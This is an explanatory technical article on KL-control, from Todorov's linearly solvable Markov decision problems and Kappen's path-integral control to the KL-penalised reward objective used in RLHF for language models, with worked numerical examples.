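# KL-control: from linearly solvable optimal control to the reinforcement learning objective for language models

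## Control problems, KL divergence and language models as policies

KL-control is a class of optimal control problems in which steering a system has a price. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered behaviour and the behaviour the system would show if nothing steered it. Emanuel Todorov, of the University of Washington, and the physicist Hilbert Kappen worked out the theory in the 2000s. Companies that build language models now optimise the same quantity when they train a model on human judgements of its answers. In one line, the aim is to

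maximise E[r] − β · KL(π||π0).

Here π is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action or, for a language model, of each piece of text. E[r] is its average reward. The reference π0 is the unsteered behaviour, and KL(π||π0) measures how far π has moved from it, in units called nats. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. At β = 0, only the reward counts. As β grows, the best policy moves closer to π0.

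*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and its use on language models to Ziegler et al. (2019) and Korbak et al. (2022). Training on human preferences has a separate history. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats Christiano et al. (2017) as the main early reference. They trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. Ziegler et al. applied that method to language models, and it became a standard recipe with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

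### Markov decision problems

A Markov decision problem is the usual mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), where p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Each step also has a cost or a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat, the state is the room temperature and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The physics of the room determines the transition probabilities, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target.

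An action with a low immediate cost can lead to a state where later costs are high, so taking the lowest-cost action at every step does not solve such a problem. A good choice has to account for the optimal cost-to-go v(s), the smallest expected cost achievable from state s onward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two states in which a robot is the same distance from a target. The cost-to-go can be much larger in one of them if the robot is moving rapidly away from the target.

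A walker can be in one of three states: start, bog or hut. The walk ends at the hut, so v(hut) = 0. From the start, the walker can take a road, which costs 2.5 and always leads to the hut, or a short cut, which costs 1 and leads to the hut or the bog with probability 1/2 each. From the bog, the walker can wade or call a guide. Each attempt at wading costs 1 and reaches the hut with probability 1/4; otherwise the walker stays in the bog. Calling a guide costs 5 and always gets the walker to the hut.

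The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these values together. The cost-to-go of a state is the immediate cost of the best action plus the expected cost-to-go of wherever that action leads:

v(s) = min over a of { cost(s, a) + E[v(s′)] }.

For the walker this gives

v(bog) = min{ 1 + ¾ · v(bog), 5 } = 4

v(start) = min{ 1 + ½ · v(bog), 2.5 } = min{ 3, 2.5 } = 2.5.

The road is best, although its immediate cost is two and a half times that of the short cut. If the guide's fee falls to 2, then v(bog) = 2 and the short cut's total cost is 1 + 1 = 2. The short cut is now the best action at the start, although nothing at the start has changed.

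The minimum makes the equation hard to solve in general. If the policy is fixed, for example as the short cut followed by wading, the minimum disappears and leaves two linear equations in two unknowns, v(bog) = 1 + ¾ · v(bog) and v(start) = 1 + ½ · v(bog). Evaluating a fixed policy always means solving a linear system with one unknown per state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With the minimum, each state has its own small optimisation, which depends on the results of the others. If each of n states offers k actions, there are kⁿ ways to choose one action per state. The walker has four such choices, and a problem with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰.

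Standard algorithms avoid that enumeration by iterating. Value iteration puts a guess for v into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the minimum in each state, and repeats with the result. With the guide at 5 again and an initial guess of zero everywhere, the first five sweeps give the walker's value at the start as 1, 1.5, 1.88, 2.16 and 2.37. The short cut looks best in each of them, and only the sixth sweep selects the road and reaches 2.5. Policy iteration solves the linear system for one policy, improves the policy in each state, and repeats until nothing changes. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, objects that the Bellman equation defines v only implicitly, as the solution to an optimisation that must still be solved. He therefore proposed a class of problems in which the minimum has an explicit formula and the equation becomes linear.

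That remedy does not reduce the number of states. Murphy notes that exact solution often takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions. But the number of states grows rapidly as a state combines more variables, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. For text, where every unfinished sentence is a separate state, this is probably the larger of the two obstacles.

### KL divergence as the price of steering

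Todorov's formula depends on measuring the size of an action by KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p||q) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) ),

which is the expected value under p of log(p/q). With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. One can read it as the average strength of the evidence, from a single draw out of p, that the draw came from p and not from q.

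Compare a coin that lands heads 90% of the time with a fair one:

KL((0.9, 0.1)||(0.5, 0.5)) = 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats

KL((0.5, 0.5)||(0.9, 0.1)) = 0.5 · log 0.556 + 0.5 · log 5 = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not strictly a distance, though people who train language models routinely call it one. In KL-control the policy is the first argument, so the average is taken over the policy's own behavior.

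The same coins show how the objective trades reward against divergence. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0, and the reference is the fair coin.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from the fair coin | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% heads | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Always heads | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

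At β = 1 the biased coin scores best of the three, because gaining the last tenth of reward increases the divergence penalty by more than a tenth. At β = 0.1 the penalty is small enough that the certain coin scores best. The exact optimum over all coins is the tilted distribution, which gives tails some probability at every positive β.

The divergence is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference, because the ratio of their probabilities then has a zero denominator. Todorov defines the passive dynamics as how the system moves without control, and requires the controller to give zero probability to every transition that has zero probability under these dynamics. This keeps the divergence well defined and excludes physically impossible moves, such as a jump straight to the goal.

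A policy can, however, drop an outcome that the reference produces and still have a finite KL divergence from it. The always-heads policy drops tails, which the reference produces half the time, and its divergence is only 0.69 nats. Raising an outcome's probability from 0.001 to one half, with all others scaled down proportionally, gives a divergence of about 2.8 nats. KL-control can thus reweight what the reference already does, sometimes drastically, but it cannot add anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

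### Language models and human feedback

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The term for such a model is autoregressive. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

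π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the probability of a single token is usually above zero, while that of a sequence can be astronomically small. Because few tokens are strictly impossible, Todorov's ban on impossible moves becomes, for text, a very large penalty on improbable ones.

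There are too many possible answers to compute the divergence by summing over all of them. In practice, as Lambert explains, a program samples answers from π and averages log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over them. The value for a single sample can be negative, although the divergence cannot. For example, a toss of tails from the 90% coin contributes log 0.2, or about −1.6.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Developers first train a pretrained model on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. In the last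 stage, the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the last stage.

The reference π0 is usually a frozen copy of the model from before that last stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty is used because the reward model makes mistakes, which a policy that maximises the score alone may exploit. When the policy stays close to the reference, the reward model scores the kind of text it was trained on. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations used such a penalty as of 2026.

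In RLHF, unlike in textbook reinforcement learning, the policy starts out competent instead of random, the reward usually arrives once for the whole answer, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Lambert accordingly treats the complete answer as one action. One can also treat each token as an action and the unfinished text as the state. Each transition then just adds the chosen token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. This closely resembles Todorov's setting, where the controller also sets the probabilities of the next state directly.

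### Signs and notation

Control engineers minimise cost, while researchers in reinforcement learning maximise reward. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that the two formulations are equivalent for all the standard ways of adding up costs. Converting between them requires a change of sign. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) define reward as negative cost and value as negative cost-to-go, and *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a similar glossary. In reward terms, the walker's value at the start is V(start) = −2.5, and the Bellman equation takes a maximum instead of a minimum.

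Todorov's cost is a state cost q plus the KL divergence, without the coefficient β that the language-model objective puts on the KL term. Dividing the language-model objective by β gives E[r]/β − KL(π||π0), and maximising this is the same as minimising E[−r/β] + KL(π||π0). A reward r therefore corresponds to a cost of −r/β in Todorov's units, and halving β has the same effect on the best policy as doubling every reward.

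| Symbol | In control | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| s | state of the system | the prompt and the text so far |
| a | control | the next token |
| x, y | not used | the prompt, the complete answer |
| π | controlled dynamics | the model in training |
| π0 | passive dynamics | the frozen reference model |
| r | minus the cost | the score of an answer |
| V | minus the cost-to-go | expected reward still to come, less the KL penalty still to come |
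| β | temperature, often λ or c | KL coefficient |
| z = exp(V/β) | desirability, the quantity in which Todorov's equation is linear | the same function of V |

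## Todorov's linearly solvable decision problems

In the walker's problem, "road" and "short cut" are only names for two sets of transition probabilities. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, a paper for the 2006 NIPS machine learning conference, drops such names and lets the controller choose the probabilities directly. Each state then offers infinitely many choices, but because probabilities vary continuously, calculus can find the best ones. When the penalty for a choice is a KL divergence, a short formula gives the best probabilities.

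### From a minimum to a linear equation

Let p(s′|s) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under the passive dynamics, and u(s′|s) the probability that the controller imposes in its place. For a language model these become π0 and π. Each step costs

q(s) + KL(u(·|s)||p(·|s)),

where the dot stands for all possible next states. The state cost q can be any function of the state. The Bellman equation is then

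v(s) = q(s) + min over u of Σ u(s′|s) · { log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ) + v(s′) }.

The 2006 paper finds the minimum with Lagrange multipliers. In 2009 Todorov gave a shorter derivation.

The derivation starts by writing the cost-to-go as a logarithm. Define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), so that a low cost-to-go means a high desirability. Then v(s′) = −log z(s′), and the expression in braces becomes

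log( u(s′|s) / ( p(s′|s) · z(s′) ) ).

The sum now looks like the KL divergence between u and the product p·z. It is not quite one, because the values of p·z do not add up to 1 over the next states. They add up to

G(s) = Σ p(s′|s) · z(s′),

which is the average desirability of the next state when nothing steers the system. Dividing p·z by G(s) gives a proper probability distribution, and the correction leaves the sum as a separate term, −log G(s):

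v(s) = q(s) − log G(s) + min over u of KL( u(·|s) || p(·|s) · z(·) / G(s) ).

Only the last term depends on u. Its smallest value is zero, which it reaches when the two distributions are equal. The optimal control is therefore

u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) · z(s′) / G(s).

What remains of the Bellman equation is v(s) = q(s) − log G(s). Changing the sign and exponentiating both sides gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · Σ p(s′|s) · z(s′).

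The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in z. At a final state, z is the exponential of minus the final cost.

The walker can serve as an example, without the road and the guide. Let the short cut and the wading supply the passive dynamics, with their old probabilities and costs, to which the KL divergence is now added. Since z(hut) = 1,

z(bog) = e⁻¹ · ( ¼ + ¾ · z(bog) ), so z(bog) = 0.127

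z(start) = e⁻¹ · ( ½ + ½ · z(bog) ) = 0.207.

The cost-to-go is 2.06 from the bog and 1.57 from the start, compared with 4 and 3 without steering. In the bog, the optimal control raises the chance of reaching the hut at each attempt from 0.25 to 0.72, which adds a KL penalty of 0.49 nats per attempt.

Todorov's 2009 claim that this work had no precursors in discrete problems is probably too strong. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) cites Kárný (1996), who had already treated control as matching a target distribution under KL divergence. Kárný's solution also replaces minimisation with expectations. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) acknowledge in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the identity behind the derivation was used earlier in Bayesian statistics. The new contribution in 2006 seems to have been the general class of discrete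 decision problems with arbitrary state costs and a linear Bellman equation.

### Why the best coin still lands heads

Todorov's smallest example has a single decision. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. The desirabilities are e⁻¹ = 0.37 for heads and 1 for tails, so

u*(heads) = (0.5 · 0.37) / (0.5 · 0.37 + 0.5 · 1) = 0.27.

| Coin | Expected state cost | KL from the fair coin | Total |
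|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 27% heads | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Always tails | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As with the earlier coins, complete certainty is not optimal. A coin that lands heads 1% of the time has an expected state cost 0.01 higher than one that never does, but its KL divergence is 0.056 lower. As the probability of heads approaches zero, the divergence added per unit of further reduction grows without bound, so no finite cost on heads can make its optimal probability exactly zero.

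The formula for u* gives the same result in general. The optimal probability of a move is proportional to p·z, which is positive whenever the passive dynamics allow the move and the cost-to-go after it is finite. The optimal control is therefore random wherever the passive dynamics allow more than one next state with a finite cost-to-go. If p is zero for a move, its optimal probability is also zero, however desirable the next state.

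Todorov also interprets the KL cost as a payment. Before each move, the controller announces a price, log(u/p), for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is negative for a state the controller has made less likely, so the controller receives money if that state occurs. For the optimal coin, tails has a price of 0.38 and heads a price of −0.62. Adding the state costs, 0 for tails and 1 for heads, gives both outcomes a total of 0.38. At the optimum, price plus cost-to-go is always equal across all reachable next states, so moving a little probability from one to another gains nothing.

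As a result, the optimal controller favors situations in which errors do little harm. Todorov illustrates this with a small graph on which every step costs 1 until the system reaches the goal. At one node, all the available paths are equally short, so the controller leaves the random walk unchanged and the cost-to-go is just the number of steps. At another node, only one of the moves leads along a shortest path. Steering towards it adds 0.6 nats to the cost, so the cost-to-go is higher than the number of steps to the goal.

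### Solving the equation

For states numbered 1 to n, the linear equation is z = Mz. Each row of the matrix M contains the passive transition probabilities out of one state, multiplied by that state's exp(−q). The values at the final states are known, which leaves one linear equation for each of the other states. A computer can solve this system directly and has to do so only once. Policy iteration solves such a system in the first half of every step, so Todorov counts solving the whole problem as half a step of policy iteration.

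The alternative is power iteration, a standard method for finding a vector that a matrix changes only in scale. In the 2006 version, z starts at 1 everywhere, and the program repeatedly multiplies it by M. Todorov calls this Z iteration. For the walker in the bog, the values 1, 0.368, 0.193, 0.145, 0.132 and 0.128 approach the solution of 0.127. Each multiplication reduces the error to 28% of its previous size, because e⁻¹ · ¾ = 0.28.

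Todorov proved that the iteration always converges if a final state is reachable from everywhere and state costs are not negative. The error shrinks by a constant factor, the largest eigenvalue of the part of M that connects non-final states to one another. This factor is smaller when state costs are high or when the passive dynamics often lead to a final state. On randomly generated problems, the number of iterations did not grow systematically with the number of states, but this may not hold for every kind of problem. Each multiplication passes information across only one transition, so the value of a state 1,000 moves from the goal cannot depend on where the goal is until there have been at least 1,000 multiplications.

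### Z-learning

Both methods need to know p and q. If they are unknown, the linear equation still allows learning from experience, because its right-hand side is an average over passive moves. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

z(s) = E[ exp(−total state cost) ],

where the average is over complete random trajectories from s under the passive dynamics. One could let the system run many times and average the results. Kappen's path-integral control uses the continuous-time counterpart of this formula. Todorov's Z-learning usually converges faster, because it updates an estimate ẑ after every single move from s to s′:

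ẑ(s) ← (1 − η) · ẑ(s) + η · exp(−q(s)) · ẑ(s′).

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, decreases over time. Suppose the walker's estimate for the bog is 0.2 and η is 0.1. An attempt that reaches the hut raises the estimate to 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.37 · 1 = 0.217. A failed attempt lowers it to 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.37 · 0.2 = 0.187. Failures are three times as common as successes, so on average the estimate falls towards the correct value of 0.127.

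The usual algorithm for this kind of task is Q-learning. It estimates a cost Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and each update takes a minimum over the actions in the next state. Like Z-learning, it can learn the optimal costs while the system behaves randomly. But Z-learning keeps only one number per state, takes no minimum, and does not need to observe the control costs.

Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning on grid worlds, in which the system moves between neighbouring cells until it reaches a goal. Q-learning needs a list of actions and Z-learning has none, so they could not be compared directly. Todorov therefore built a conventional version of each problem. In every cell of this version, one action produced exactly the optimal transition probabilities u*, and the other actions assigned the same probabilities to different neighbours. All actions had the same cost, so the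 two versions had identical optimal costs-to-go. In the 2006 test, both algorithms learned from random behaviour. They converged equally fast on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

The 2009 test used a grid with obstacles and up to nine possible next cells, with ten repetitions and learning rates tuned by hand for each algorithm. Z-learning again had the lower error. Both algorithms improved when they chose moves using their current estimates instead of at random, though Q-learning still took a random action 10% of the time. The design is fair in that both algorithms have the same answer to find, but it favours Z-learning because every cost in these problems already has the required form, and because Q-learning has to estimate up to nine numbers per cell while Z-learning estimates one.

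In *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Todorov (2014) notes that learning from passive behaviour has a practical drawback, because an uncontrolled system may rarely visit the low-cost states that matter most. A controller that follows its current best guess û visits them more often, but the update then averages over the wrong distribution. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying the last term of the update by p(s′|s)/û(s′|s). Computing that ratio requires a model of the passive dynamics, and part of the appeal of Z-learning was that it needed no such model.

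Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an update of this form converges to the correct values if the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Rates proportional to 1/t meet this condition.

### Adding solutions together

A linear equation has another useful property: the sum of two solutions is again a solution. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, a NIPS paper from 2009, used this to build the solution of a new problem out of old ones. The problems must share the same passive dynamics, state costs and set of final states, and may differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. Suppose that the new final cost f satisfies

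exp(−f) = w₁ · exp(−f₁) + w₂ · exp(−f₂) + …

at every final state, for some fixed weights w. Then the same sum holds for the desirabilities everywhere:

z(s) = w₁ · z₁(s) + w₂ · z₂(s) + …

The new optimal control law is a mixture of the old ones. In state s, the share of law k is wₖzₖ(s) / Σ wⱼzⱼ(s), so a law's share grows with the desirability zₖ(s) of that state in its own component problem.

Take a corridor with five positions, 0 to 4, and an exit at each end. The passive dynamics are a step left or right with equal probability, and each step costs 0.223, so that exp(−q) = 0.8. One component problem has a free exit on the left and an infinitely costly one on the right; the other has the reverse. If both exits are free, the desirabilities add up with weights of 1:

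| Position | z, left exit only | z, right exit only | z, both exits free | Share of the "leave left" law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.094 | 0.588 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.471 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.494 | 0.588 | 16% |

If the right exit now has a final cost of 1, its weight falls to e⁻¹ = 0.37, and the shares in the middle of the corridor become 73% and 27%, with no new equation to solve. These are the same numbers as in the coin example because both exits are equally far from the middle, so only the final cost distinguishes them.

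Composition applies the weights to e^(−cost) rather than to the final costs. If the two component costs at a final state are 0 and 10 and each has a weight of ½, the combined cost is −log(½ + ½ · e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.69, whereas averaging the costs would give 5. Because the low cost dominates, the combined task is closer to "reach one of these goals" than to "reach a compromise between them".

In one demonstration, Todorov modelled a two-joint human arm reaching for a target, using about 20 million discrete states. The iterative solver needed about 30 iterations and took less than two minutes. Mixing the control laws for two distant targets produced a controller that took the hand to one or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand on the way. Another demonstration used a disc-shaped region with 24,520 interior states, 4,163 exit states and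 a family of 200 final costs. Forty to seventy components were enough to approximate z well. The cost-to-go, −log z, was harder to approximate because near the boundary the approximate z sometimes fell below zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

Recent work in reinforcement learning uses the same property to handle changing goals. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies a matrix that records, for each pair of states, the exponentiated rewards along all passive routes between them. With this matrix and the passive transition probabilities, one can directly compute the optimal values for any new set of final rewards. Esterhuysen and Jonsson's smaller matrix has one column for each final state, which for the corridor gives the two component columns in the table above. Both matrices depend on the rewards along the way, so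 neither can be reused if those rewards change.

### Tests on routers, a machine and a car

Few practical problems have a KL cost, so most of Todorov's experiments test whether the linear method can solve or closely approximate conventional problems.

Finding shortest paths in a graph can be treated as a linearly solvable decision problem. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the links, and every node except the destination has the same state cost ρ. The cost-to-go v is then ρ times the number of steps, plus the KL costs. The KL costs are bounded, since choosing one of k equally likely moves with certainty has a KL cost of only log k. As ρ grows, the state costs therefore dominate, and v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path.

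Todorov tested this shortest-path method on a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. The true path lengths ran from 1 to 15. At ρ = 40 the estimates exceeded them by less than 1, so rounding down gave the exact length for every node. The computation was about 5 times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same task, with both programs equally optimised. Todorov had not yet compared the method thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms, so the result shows an advantage only over dynamic programming.

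Todorov tested how the choice of ρ affects the result by repeating the calculation 500 times for each of ten values between 25 and 70, with one to five random destinations. Low values left some path lengths too long by 1, high values produced desirabilities too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, and a range of values in between caused neither error. At ρ = 40, a node 15 steps from its destination has a desirability of roughly 10⁻²⁶¹. At ρ = 70 it would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶, which is below the range of double-precision numbers.

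The machine-repair test started from a conventional problem with a list of actions. A machine has 100 levels of wear and runs for 50 time steps. Operating it costs 0.02 per level of wear at each step, and it tends to deteriorate. The operator chooses one of ten levels of repair, from 0 to 9, at a cost of 0.1 per level. To bring this into the linear class, Todorov solved for passive dynamics p and a state cost q under which each of the ten actions has exactly its original cost:

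q(s) + KL( action's transition probabilities || p(·|s) ) = original cost of the action.

This problem contains all the original actions and many that the real operator does not have. After solving it, Todorov replaced each optimal u* with the most similar real action. The approximate costs-to-go matched the true ones with an R² of 0.993 (1 would be a perfect linear relation) over 5,000 combinations of wear and time. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, and a random policy cost 64% more. An earlier grid-world test in the 2006 paper gave an R² of 0.986.

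These are good approximations, but Todorov had no theoretical bound on their error. The method also requires that all actions in a state can lead to the same set of next states. If one action gives a next state zero probability and another does not, the 2006 paper replaces the zero with a small positive number. Conventional problems with deterministic actions all need this change.

In the last test, a car had to park on a hill using as little time and energy as possible. Position and velocity are continuous, and Todorov divided them into a grid of 101 by 101 states. The conventional version also divided the acceleration into 101 values, which the linear version did not need. Z iteration, policy iteration and value iteration all produced controllers that performed equally well. Z iteration was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration.

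Those factors compare numbers of updates, each roughly one matrix-vector multiplication, rather than running times. They understate the advantage because they leave out the time the two conventional methods spend finding minima. When policy iteration instead solved each linear system exactly, it needed ten rounds, while the linear method needs the equivalent of one. Together, the tests support the claim that the linear form saves work per state. However, they all enumerate the states, from about 5,000 combinations for the machine to some 190,000 for the routers, so they are not evidence about problems with too many states to list.

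### What the construction requires

One of several restrictions Todorov names is that the control cost must be a KL divergence, though the state cost can be chosen freely. Esterhuysen and Jonsson and Tse and colleagues both multiply the divergence by a coefficient like β. This scales the whole control cost, so a designer cannot use it to penalize particular actions separately, for example because one of them uses more fuel.

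*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) showed that the equation is also linear when KL divergence is replaced with a Rényi divergence. These divergences form a family with a parameter α, and Todorov's original problems are the limit α → 0. Positive α makes the controller risk-averse, and negative α makes it risk-seeking. On a terrain with two hills, the risk-averse controller kept to the lower, broader hill, while the risk-seeking controller favored the taller, steeper one.

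A more serious restriction, according to Todorov, is that control and noise must be able to cause the same transitions. As Dvijotham and Todorov put it, anything that the controller can accomplish could also happen by chance, and vice versa. This excludes a car that a side wind can push out of its lane but whose only control is the accelerator. In discrete problems, the controller must also have actions that produce the probabilities u*. If wading is the walker's only real option in the bog, no policy can raise the chance of reaching the hut from 0.25 to 0.72. Esterhuysen and Jonsson state this assumption explicitly and note that deterministic problems satisfy it, since a random choice among actions can then produce any distribution over the next states. Text generation is one such problem. For random environments, Bhole and colleagues penalise changes to the policy and to the environment's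 transitions separately, and recover a linear equation in a risk-seeking version where both penalties have the same weight.

The noise also determines the control cost. Making an outcome certain has a control cost of 0.69 nats if its passive probability is one half and 6.9 nats if it is one in a thousand. Steering a system with little noise therefore has a high control cost, even when the real effort is small. Raising the state costs partly compensates for this, until exp(−q) becomes too small to compute with, as it did for the routers.

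Discounting, finally, destroys the linearity. Textbook reinforcement learning often multiplies each future cost by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. The Bellman equation then contains γ·v(s′) instead of v(s′), and since exp(−γv) = z^γ, the same derivation ends in

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · Σ p(s′|s) · z(s′)^γ.

With discounting, the equation contains a sum of powers of z, which is not linear in z, so adding two solutions no longer gives another solution. Todorov observed that repeated substitution still converged quickly. Without discounting, the equation stays linear for the total cost up to a final state, the total over a fixed number of steps, and the average cost per step. In the average-cost case, M multiplies z by a constant that depends on the average cost. RLHF usually doesn't use discounting, and its answers end, so it avoids this difficulty.

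## Kappen's path-integral control in continuous time

Todorov tested his method only on problems whose states could be listed one by one. This is impossible for a robot arm with six joints, because its state has six angles and six speeds, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ cells. Kappen, of Radboud University in Nijmegen, reached the same kind of linear equation in continuous time and showed how to solve it for a single state by simulating random paths, without a grid. He published the theory in two papers in 2005, the short *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* and the longer *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*.

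### The system and its cost-to-go

The state x moves according to

dx = (b(x, t) + u) dt + dξ.

The drift b is the motion without control, u is the control, and dξ is a random kick with mean zero and variance ν·dt. Variances add up over time, so noise alone spreads the state by about √(νT) in a time T. The controller minimises

E[ φ(final state) + ∫ ( ½Ru² + q(x, t) ) dt ],

where φ is the end cost, q the state cost per unit of time and R the price of control. The drift and the costs φ and q can be as complicated as one likes. The control cannot: it has to add to the motion, and its cost has to be quadratic, so that steering twice as hard costs four times as much.

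In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. With a one-dimensional state and J for the optimal cost-to-go, it is

−∂J/∂t = min over u of { ½Ru² + q + (b + u) · ∂J/∂x + ½ν · ∂²J/∂x² }.

The left side is the rate at which the cost-to-go falls as time passes. The right side contains the cost incurred at this moment, the change in J due to motion along its slope, and the change due to noise. Noise is equally likely to push the state left or right, so the effect of the slope averages out and the noise term depends on the curvature of J. At a minimum of J, for example, a push in either direction raises the cost-to-go.

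The minimizing control is u = −(1/R) · ∂J/∂x, which pushes x toward lower J, more strongly when R is small. Substituting this u into the equation leaves the term −(1/2R) · (∂J/∂x)². The square makes the equation nonlinear, and the usual numerical methods then need a grid over x.

### The log transform and its price

Kappen removes the square by writing J = −λ log ψ. The new function ψ is the desirability of the previous section, with a temperature λ. Two terms of the equation now contain the squared slope of ψ:

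−(1/2R) · (∂J/∂x)² = −(λ²/2R) · (ψ′/ψ)²

½ν · ∂²J/∂x² = (λν/2) · (ψ′/ψ)² − (λν/2) · ψ″/ψ.

The squares cancel if λ = Rν. What remains is linear in ψ:

∂ψ/∂t = (q/λ) · ψ − b · ψ′ − ½ν · ψ″,

with ψ = exp(−φ/λ) at the final time.

Kappen traces the transform to Erwin Schrödinger, who used it in the early days of quantum mechanics, and names Fleming (1978) as the first to apply it to control. In a later review, *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, Kappen and Ruiz (2015) also credit Fleming and Mitter (1982) with observing that estimating the hidden path of certain random processes is equivalent to a control problem. Kappen seems to have added path sampling as a practical method and the analysis of how noise changes the best plan. He calls the resemblance to quantum mechanics superficial, since the quantum case has two coupled equations and the control case only one.

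In one dimension, λ = Rν just defines λ, but in several dimensions R and ν are matrices and the condition becomes λI = Rν, where I is the identity matrix. If both matrices are diagonal, the cost weight in R times the noise variance in ν must be the same in every direction, so a direction with four times the noise variance must have a quarter of the cost weight. No control is possible in a direction without noise. A motor that pushes a pendulum, for example, changes its speed directly but its angle only through the speed, so the noise may act only on the speed. This condition is Todorov's requirement that control and noise cause the same transitions, and under it the quadratic control cost is a KL divergence.

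The noise thus determines every control penalty up to one common factor. *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal, 2010) defends this as reasonable because a system with large disturbances needs strong corrections, and it would be odd to penalize an unreliable control heavily. This argument supports accepting the condition when an engineer can choose the penalties freely, but not when they come from fuel use or wear.

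### Averaging over uncontrolled paths

The linear equation has an explicit solution, known as the Feynman–Kac formula:

ψ(x, t) = E[ exp( −(φ + ∫ q dt) / λ ) ].

The average is over all random paths that start at x and move with u = 0. Physicists call an integral over paths a path integral, which gives the method its name. The cost-to-go under the best control is −λ log ψ, even though the formula contains no control.

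To estimate ψ at one state, a program can proceed as follows.

1. Start N simulated particles at x.
2. In each short time step, move every particle by b·dt plus a random kick.
3. Remove each particle with probability q·dt/λ. A path with a high state cost is thus unlikely to survive, which has the same effect on average as multiplying its weight by exp(−∫ q dt/λ).
4. At the final time, give each survivor the weight exp(−φ/λ) and each removed particle the weight zero.
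5. Add up the weights and divide by N, counting the removed particles too.

The same particles also give an estimate of the control. The estimate of u·dt is the weighted average of their first random kicks, so kicks that led to better outcomes count for more. Suppose three particles survive with first kicks of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and carry 60%, 10% and 30% of the total weight. The average is 0.12 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.14, so the controller should push in the positive direction.

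Three particles are far too few in practice. A single noise kick has a typical size of √(ν·dt), and dividing by dt to get u turns this into √(ν/dt), which grows as the time step shrinks. Kappen and Ruiz therefore average the noise over a short but finite interval, which is slightly wrong in theory but more stable numerically.

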